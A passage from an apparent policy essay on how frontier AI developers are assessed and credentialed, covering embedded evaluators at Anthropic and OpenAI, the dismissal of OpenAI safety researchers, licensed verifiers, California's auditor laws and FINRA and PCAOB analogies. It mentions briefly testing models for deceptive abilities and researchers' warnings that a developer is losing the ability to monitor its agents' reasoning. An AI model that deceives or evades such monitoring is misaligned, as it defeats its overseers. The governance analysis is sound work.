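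Embedded evaluators are meant to deepen access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to them on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic itself calls the comparison imperfect. The important difference for capture is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions.

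The contracts signed since September vary widely. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The table compares four of the arrangements.

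| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
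| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced 16 November | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

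Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say the November agreements fall short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

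Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The programme may still meet OpenAI's obligations under the White House Accord, and OpenAI presented it that way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but does not specify how much they must see.

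### The OpenAI dismissals

Restrictions on talking to staff matter more because of a dispute at OpenAI in early October. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

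Balesni's account is similar. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the message of the dismissals to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups.

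Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's statement of 9 October. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including these three, for raising safety concerns. It also declined to discuss the case further, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

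The researchers Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders, which is harder to check. That fear could be justified even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because an engineer who doesn't know what the company will treat as a breach has reason to say less.

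The law could compel access, but this has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes deeper changes harder. Companies could still volunteer more than the minimum, though. Without a legal right to evidence, an assessor can at best report a refusal and draw the worst reasonable conclusion from it. Financial auditors already do something similar, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI.

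### The trade-off between access and independence

An evaluator that learns more of a developer's secrets usually has to accept more restrictions. Reuters reports that developers discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An exclusive arrangement would protect trade secrets, but it would leave the evaluator dependent on one developer and unable to compare that developer with others.

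Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Full independence is hard for an embedded team, which uses the company's offices and hardware. METR has kept its six embedded staff separate from its other work, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. This allows METR to work with several developers without leaking their secrets, but it leaves few colleagues able to challenge the team's judgement.

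Unsolicited ratings are at the other extreme. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI rates their safety frameworks. Developers do not hire these raters, set their criteria or approve their reports. These ratings therefore satisfy more of the five premises than most current assessments of frontier models do, but they rest on much less evidence.

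Raters depend mainly on what a developer publishes or chooses to tell them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes had tested its models, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. A rater could confirm some of this from published reports, but could not tell from the answer whether the testers had enough time or whether OpenAI changed its plans because of what they found. According to Brundage and colleagues, experts who grade companies for the Index may also use private knowledge, but they do so informally.

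A developer cannot buy a better grade from a rater that issues unsolicited ratings, but it can influence the grade by choosing what to disclose. If Larkfield publishes an impressive safety framework and doesn't mention the tests it waived, the rater has no way to find out. Unsolicited ratings are therefore better at showing that a developer has disclosed little than at detecting false claims.

Access and independence conflict mainly because the developer grants the access. Bank examiners can have both because the law gives them a right of access. Until AI evaluators have a similar right, an insurer has to consider both how much access an evaluator had and how much independence it gave up to get it.

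### Publication and withdrawal

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic's position seemed to soften by 8 October, and its agreement with METR a week later included no veto. Anthropic said the sources' account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an evaluation contract that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

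A developer can influence a report even without a veto over it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The evaluators stood by their findings, but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

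Apollo's agreement places a subtler limit on what it can publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing without knowing what the engineer had said.

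Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and training methods are valuable. But the same information may show how dangerous a model is, so the developer, which has the most reason to hide it, should not make the final decision about what is confidential. Letting METR dispute redactions publicly partly addresses this problem by making excessive redaction embarrassing, though outsiders still can't judge who is right.

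Evaluators seem able to publish unwelcome findings. In November, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed others in the field and led to calls for regulation. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic controls everything METR writes, though one report does not show that evaluators never hold back.

These evaluators do not issue certificates, so they have nothing to withdraw. An ISO certifier can withdraw a certificate, but it may lose the client by doing so. A membership body can expel a member, but the other members would have to antagonize a company whose dues they need and which may later vote on their own cases.

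### Who polices the assessor

Accreditation bodies supervise accredited ISO certifiers. No comparable body supervises the evaluators of frontier models, although California has passed laws to set standards for some of them and create a registry. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so for now an assessed company is helping to set the terms of its assessors' independence.

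When nobody supervises evaluators, people can credit an evaluator with authority it never claimed. METR had to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The word "assessor" can now cause similar confusion, because OpenAI uses it for both METR and Goodfire, whose role looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

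Membership bodies seldom have a supervisor other than their own members. Courts and regulators can punish a false statement or an unlawful exclusion, but they don't normally check whether a body's inspections were thorough.

A second body that supervises the assessor makes capture harder, because developers would have to influence both without either exposing the other. The supervisor may need policing too, however, and supervision doesn't guarantee good assessments. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues note that its inspections have repeatedly found careless audits and too much box-ticking. Supervision has not cured the problem, but it has brought the weak audits to public attention.

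The table compares an ordinary membership body with the certificates and assessments available to frontier developers in late 2026.

| Premise | Ordinary membership body | Certificates and assessments of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do not write the standard | No; members usually write it | Partly true; ISO/IEC 42001 is external, but dangerous capabilities have no agreed standard |
| They neither choose nor pay the assessor | Mostly no; members fund and govern the body together | Mostly false; developers choose their assessors, though METR says it takes no fees |
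| The assessor can get evidence without their goodwill | No; members decide what to share | Mostly false; access depends on contracts |
| The assessor can publish and the certifier can withdraw | Rarely; it can expel members, but they control the decision | Partly true; publication rights vary, and only certifiers have a certificate to withdraw |
| Somebody polices the assessor | Usually only the members | True of accredited ISO certifiers, but not of most model evaluators |

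Certification still has better prospects of resisting capture, because a scheme can fix every weakness in the last column and remain a certification scheme. An industry body that let outsiders set its criteria, carry out its inspections and decide expulsions would be turning membership into a certificate. For now, though, certification's advantage is clearest for certificates of management systems, which provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

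### When a captured certificate does more harm

A credential that is hard to capture can do a lot of damage if developers do capture it, because people tend to trust a certificate more than a membership known to be easy to get.

The invented figures used earlier show how much this can matter. Among 100 sound and 100 unsound developers, an honest certifier passed 90 and 20, and a captured one passed 95 and 80. Suppose an insurer covers a developer only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that the developer is sound. If *q* is the probability that the certifier has been captured, then

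*probability that a certified developer is sound = (90 + 5q) / (110 + 65q).*

This is about 82% if capture is impossible, but falls below 75% once *q* exceeds about 17%. An insurer that puts the chance of capture at one in five should therefore not rely on the certificate alone. If it does so anyway and the certifier has been captured, it could cover 80 unsound developers. It would not make this mistake with the club, because it knows that only 54% of the members are sound and so does not rely on membership.

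The argument assumes that nobody trusts memberships too much, which is doubtful. Members of the UN Global Compact gained goodwill without making expensive changes, and at least one commentator treated Meta's absence from the Frontier Model Forum as evidence about its practices. An insurer might recognize that a membership is weak evidence, but many customers would not.

It is also easier to expose capture in a certificate than in a membership. A certificate contains a definite claim, so a second assessor can repeat the checks, as engineers did in Gujarat when they caught auditors reporting false pollution readings. If an industry group promises only that its members care about safety, there is little to test. But the certificate has this advantage only if somebody has the access and the money to repeat the checks. An insurer that cannot see who chose the assessor, what the assessor examined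 or who could edit the report should give a certificate little more weight than a membership.

### Credentials as barriers to rivals

Developers might also capture a credential by making it too demanding for their competitors, most simply by making it expensive. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more. At $1 million, it would take 0.01% of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 10% from one that earns $10 million. If governments and large companies bought only from audited developers, the smaller firm might have to leave the market even if its models were safe.

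AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes this argument about the White House Accord, whose text suggests that its measures might later become law. If they did, according to the newsletter, the signatories would have written rules that fit their own organisations, while smaller rivals and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would have to build the same structures from scratch.

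The newsletter claims that every signatory already operated all four of the Accord's layers. That is doubtful, because CNA reported that after a meeting on 3 December 2026 the White House said the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The newsletter also criticizes the Accord for demanding less than the same companies had publicly asked for in September. That is odd if they wanted to keep rivals out, since a weak voluntary promise excludes few of them. To call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that the companies deliberately pushed the rules away from the public interest. AI Central shows that large developers could benefit, which is a reason to watch any later law closely but doesn't prove capture.

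Large developers could also shut out rivals without intending to, by hiring most of the assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. If evaluators embedded at one developer could not work for another, a smaller firm might meet every criterion but find no evaluator free to confirm it. The money from Anthropic and Accenture could ease this shortage if it is used to train evaluators who later work elsewhere.

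Membership can exclude rivals more directly. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so a small developer cannot join however careful it is. This rule is reasonable for a forum about frontier models, but it would become a barrier for small developers if customers treated membership as a mark of safety. An independent certifier has less reason to turn a small firm away, because it earns a fee from the firm and does not compete with it. A strict certificate may help a little-known developer win customers who would otherwise choose a better-known company.

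Whether a costly requirement protects the public or the largest firms depends on how much safety it adds for its cost. Requiring two people to approve every copy of a model's weights costs a small developer little and makes theft harder. Requiring a separate internal checking team and a committee of independent directors costs it far more in proportion to its size, and may add little safety if the company has 20 people and a model much less capable than its rivals'.

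## Designs that combine membership, certification and public supervision

Developers, their competitors and their auditors all have money at stake when they decide which safety requirements are worth the cost. A government could make that decision instead, or supervise the people who make it, without doing every inspection itself. It could license private verifiers for developers to hire, oversee the industry's own rule-making body, or inspect the auditors.

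In American finance, an industry body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) makes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a public inspector of the firms that audit listed companies. The table compares both with the licensed verifiers that several American proposals would create for AI.

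| | Licensed AI verifiers | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government sets the outcomes; verifiers devise the tests | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The board sets standards for audits, with the SEC's approval |
| Who assesses the firm | A verifier that the firm usually picks | FINRA's own examiners | A private auditor that the firm picks; the board then inspects the auditor |
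| Who pays | Usually the firm | Member firms, through fees | The firm pays its auditor; a levy on listed companies and brokers pays for inspections |
| Who can punish | Government, by withdrawing a verifier's licence or going to court | FINRA, subject to the SEC's review | The board can fine or bar auditors |
| Main route to capture | Firms shop for a lenient verifier | Members influence the rules and the budget | Auditors want to keep their clients, and inspectors may want jobs with auditors |

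### Regulatory markets

The best-known plan for licensed verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal systems at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require developers to hire one.

For example, a government might set a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Larkfield would choose a licensed regulator, which would write its own tests and rules and could replace them without waiting for a new law. Regulators would compete to meet the target more cheaply or with better methods, and a regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the target.

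The non-profit Fathom promotes a version of this plan and calls the verifiers independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers would gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty. But Fathom thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI. It also wants verifiers to examine the models with their own tools, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not require, instead of only confirming that developers do what they claim.

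Scholl points out that Fathom's version lacks a feature of Hadfield and Clark's original, which would let a private regulator penalize a developer while keeping it as a client. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier could punish Larkfield only by refusing to certify it, and would probably lose Larkfield's fees as a result.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would license verifiers to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risks. A verifier that found a serious breach or an imminent threat would tell the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the developer or penalise it. The government could therefore act without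 the verifier first having to drop the developer as a client, but only if the verifier reported the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals at about the same time. According to Fathom, Anthropic would have CAISI set the safety outcomes and let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI would have CAISI set only the auditing methods, give the government an advisory role, and let developers hire their own auditors, as the White House Accord later did. Fathom, which has spent two years developing a competing model, calls OpenAI's version the weakest. Its criticism is fair on this point, because a uniform method does not stop a developer from hiring the most lenient auditor.

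### What California has enacted

California has gone further than Congress. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the first state rules on who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone in California who sells or carries out audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must list their accreditations and describe their procedures. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the developer within the previous 12 months.

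SB 813 adds a voluntary, more selective tier of verifiers that the state itself approves. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a plan to certify verifiers by 2028. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved up some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year.

An insurer could use the register to find out who audited Larkfield and under what procedures. But registration seems mainly to collect information, so it would be weak evidence that the auditor was good. The independence rules would catch an auditor who owned shares in Larkfield or had recently run its security team, but they might miss one who hoped to work there next year if nobody else knew.

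Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and neither appears to stop them from choosing their auditor. Mondaq notes that an audit can help a developer reduce its liability for harm. This gives careful developers a reason to take part, but it also makes the credential more valuable to careless ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. That would happen here if Larkfield could use an undemanding audit to defend itself in court against someone its model had harmed.

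### What California's experts recommended

Newsom's order also asked four outside experts to suggest improvements to the state's AI safety laws, and the state published their recommendations in mid-November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards and developers should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

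The recommendations would close several of the gaps that SB 813 and AB 1405 leave open:

- Verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or skill.
- Verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and would have to give state regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.
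- The state would consider having officials assign evaluations, instead of letting developers hire auditors.
- Officials could order a developer to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a court could review the order afterwards.

The proposal to assign auditors addresses a concern that auditors themselves have raised. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which quotes him, also reports a proposed surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund a public computing service called CalCompute. The surcharge suggests that developers would still pay for their audits even if officials chose the auditor.

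Hadfield was one of the four experts, so the recommendations are not an independent endorsement of her idea. But they differ from it by including the option of having officials assign verifiers to developers, which would leave verifiers with no reason to compete for clients.

None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention licensed verifiers in the promise CalMatters quotes.

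### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that licensed verifiers would separate technical questions from political ones. Verifiers working to public standards could establish the facts about a model, and elected officials could decide what the developer must do in response. Fathom also expects competition among verifiers to improve tests, which governments struggle to keep up to date.

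Scholl doubts that anyone can insulate facts from politics in this way. He notes that vaccines are safe but have still become a political issue. This is a weak objection to verification. A legislature may well ignore a sound test result, but it would have even less evidence to rely on if the only results came from the developer.

Scholl's objection about incentives is stronger. A developer that has to hire a verifier will want one that is quick, cheap and undemanding, so verifiers will offer the least safety the government allows. Scholl expects governments to hesitate to revoke verifiers' licences, which would weaken the deterrent. He says governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and he mentions a fine of only $745,000 for accountants to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Governments would have a similar reason to protect verifiers of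 frontier AI, since so few people have the skills.

How much a licence deters leniency depends on how likely the government is to notice and how soon it acts. A verifier that cares only about money will stay strict if

*chance of losing the licence × value of the licence > gain from leniency.*

Suppose a verifier makes an extra $200,000 from a year of leniency, and its licence is worth $2 million in future profit. To make leniency unprofitable, the government has to catch more than one lenient verifier in ten. If withdrawing the licence takes ten years and the verifier discounts future money at 10% a year, the loss is worth only about $770,000 today, and the government would have to catch more than one in four. Repeating a sample of each verifier's tests soon after the originals would improve the chance and speed of detection.

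How a government rewards verifiers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which companies and private regulators copy whatever strategies earn the most. When governments paid regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learned to behave safely while regulators were looking hard, which left regulators with little to catch and little reason to invest in better methods. The market worked better when governments paid regulators by default and withheld the money from those that missed something they should have found. The result comes from simulated firms and assumes that the government can discover what a regulator missed.

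Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but verifiers could still compete on accuracy. In the Gujarat experiment, plants did not choose their auditors, and the auditors earned more when their readings were accurate. A government could similarly give more assignments to verifiers whose findings others can reproduce. For some dangerous capabilities, though, nobody yet knows how to tell which of two conflicting findings is right.

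Fathom and Scholl disagree less than they seem to. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification of ordinary harms better than compulsory verification of catastrophic ones. Without a marketplace, someone other than the developer would have to choose the verifier, which would meet most of Scholl's objection.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

Nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sends examiners into members' offices, and fines or expels members that break the rules. An expelled firm generally cannot keep operating as a broker. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, could leave it and keep selling their models.

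Members also fund FINRA, which would normally make it easy for them to capture. The SEC is meant to prevent this. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can revoke its registration. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from within it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests gradually turn the board away from the public interest.

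Supervision also makes it legally easier for a private body to be strict. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms without telling the firms why. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. Congress would probably face similar limits if it gave an AI industry body the power to shut a developer out of the market, so the body would need a public agency to supervise it.

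FINRA's record suggests that compulsory membership is a weak credential by itself. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined a decade of FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over misconduct, 44% were working in the industry again within a year. A customer therefore learns little from an adviser's registration, but can learn a good deal from the adviser's disciplinary record, which FINRA puts online. An AI body could publish its findings about each member in the same way.

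Both industry bodies and public regulators can fail to detect misconduct. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran a vast fraud for years from a company that belonged to FINRA and its predecessor. FINRA blamed its limited authority over the part of the business where the fraud took place. The SEC had that authority and received detailed warnings, but still missed the fraud.

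### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. Developers would submit each new model up to 30 days before release for tests of its hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling the model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

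The White House plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and that the three companies decided to set up a body without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a joint body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The more detailed accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, which reported that the body's founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

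Credible accounts still describe the authority as a plan with a tentative name, although an unreliable website reported a formal launch in October. According to Stan, the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors. The companies have approached possible chief executives, including Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science director. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali summary of The Information's reporting, adds that the companies had not decided whether the body would only write standards or also test models itself.

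Supporters argue that the industry cannot wait for the federal government to act. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman would welcome federal rules but believes the leading laboratories must set up a standards body even without the government's support. People involved in the plan also doubt that CAISI has the money or technical capacity to test the most advanced models. The body is meant to turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. If it did, an insurer could compare two members against the same standards, which it cannot do with their separate safety frameworks.

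The plan keeps FINRA's industry funding and rule-making but, as reported, lacks the supervisor and the compulsory membership that make FINRA strict. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. If it expelled Larkfield for releasing an untested model, Larkfield could keep selling the model and might have grounds for an antitrust claim.

The body's role in certifying auditors creates the greatest risk of capture. An auditor that had embarrassed Google would need approval from a body that Google helped to found. Even if the body's staff were scrupulous, auditors might soften their reports for fear of being refused approval. The founders could reduce this risk by leaving accreditation to an outside body, or by giving insurers, customers and academics a majority of the votes on accreditation.

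Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Council on Foreign Relations authors Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but only if its designers settle several questions first. They compare industry funding with the payments that discredited the credit-rating agencies, and warn that a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let it see. They would fund the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the AI industry, and use industry money for shared testing equipment. Developers could then help fund the laboratory without gaining financial influence over the people who decide what counts as a pass.

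FINRA's history only partly supports a reply the founders might make, that a voluntary body can grow into a supervised one. Its predecessor opened in 1939, and Congress did not require brokers to join such an association until 1983, but the SEC supervised the predecessor from the beginning. This history supports Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary participation better than it supports starting without a supervisor.

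### A public inspector of auditors

American accounting firms used to police themselves through peer review. In late 2001, while Enron was collapsing, Deloitte completed a review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) the following year.

The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. PCAOB inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They review a sample of audits, many chosen because something about the client looks risky, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

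Research on these inspections is fairly encouraging. The best evidence comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, because some countries let the PCAOB inspect these companies' auditors and others refused. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared the two groups of auditors. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences were absent before the inspections began. However, countries did not choose at random whether to admit the inspectors, so other changes in those countries at the same time may explain the differences.

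Investors also seem to trust inspected auditors more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared audit firms that the PCAOB began inspecting at different times. After inspections of a firm began, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses announced by its clients, which suggests that investors believed the figures more. Greater trust is good evidence of better audits only if investors can judge audit quality, but a credential for insurers and customers would have to produce such trust.

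Even so, many audits are still poor after more than 20 years of inspections. The PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked sufficient evidence for some part of the auditor's opinion, up from 34% in 2021. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. These percentages overstate the problem across all audits because the inspectors look for risky ones.

For years, China did not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms there. It allowed inspections in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Inspectors then found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined. The threat mattered because the PCAOB could not have gained access by request alone. AI evaluators today can do little more than request access.

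In the other episode, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used them to learn in advance which of its audits the board would inspect. KPMG reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and its staff's cheating on internal exams. The staff of a body that inspects AI evaluators would face the same temptation, since AI companies and their auditors could offer them far more money than a public body could.

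The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI, with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee their work. Such inspections need records, and California's AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. An inspector could then check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, even if the model had since changed.

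Public supervisors can also be captured or come under political pressure. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. This is partly why it proposes that private auditors do the assessments, with Congress protecting the agency that oversees them. An administration that wanted AI companies to grow quickly could still appoint a lenient head or understaff the agency.

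### Who should pay the assessor

Under the PCAOB, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although Congress assigned both tasks to a committee of independent directors and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Four other arrangements would weaken or break this link between an AI developer and its assessor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | How well tested |
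|---|---|---|
| Official or random assignment | A regulator or a lottery | A randomised trial in Gujarat, with other changes; a study of assigned auditors in South Korea |
| A pool funded by a levy | Whoever runs the pool | Part of the Gujarat trial; never tested alone |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | Long used for boilers, but without a controlled test |
| Payment by regulators | The regulator | Common in banking; one strong comparison of different regulators |

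Whoever pays assessors would have to cover their computing costs as well as their salaries. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model output, and Stan reports that OpenAI paid for the credits. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but an evaluator that could not afford such a bill would depend on the developer for the resources it needs.

#### Assignment by an official or by lottery

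If assessors are assigned, a developer can't choose a friendly one, even if it still pays for the assessment. South Korea has long let its financial regulator designate auditors for some companies. *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) found fewer signs of manipulation in the profits reported by companies with designated auditors. The regulator usually designated auditors for companies that already looked troubled, so those auditors may have been careful because of the risk rather than because the regulator had chosen them.

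After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which credit-rating agencies would rate some securities. The final law replaced this with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never adopted the system, so its effect on the quality of ratings is unknown.

For AI, assigning assessors to developers would work best where several assessors could do the job. If only two organisations could test a model's biological abilities, Larkfield would soon know both, and a lottery between them would change little. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that its clearinghouse make the assignments and use the same scheme to bring new auditors into the market, which would ease the shortage of assessors if it worked.

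#### A levy on the industry

A levy can fund audits without charging each developer the full cost of its own. The PCAOB collects its levy from listed companies largely according to their size, and doing the same with AI developers would help the small ones. If ten audits cost $1 million each and the developers earn $100 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.01% of revenue would cover the audits. A developer with revenue of $10 million would pay $1,000 instead of $1 million, so the cost of an audit would no longer keep it out of the market.

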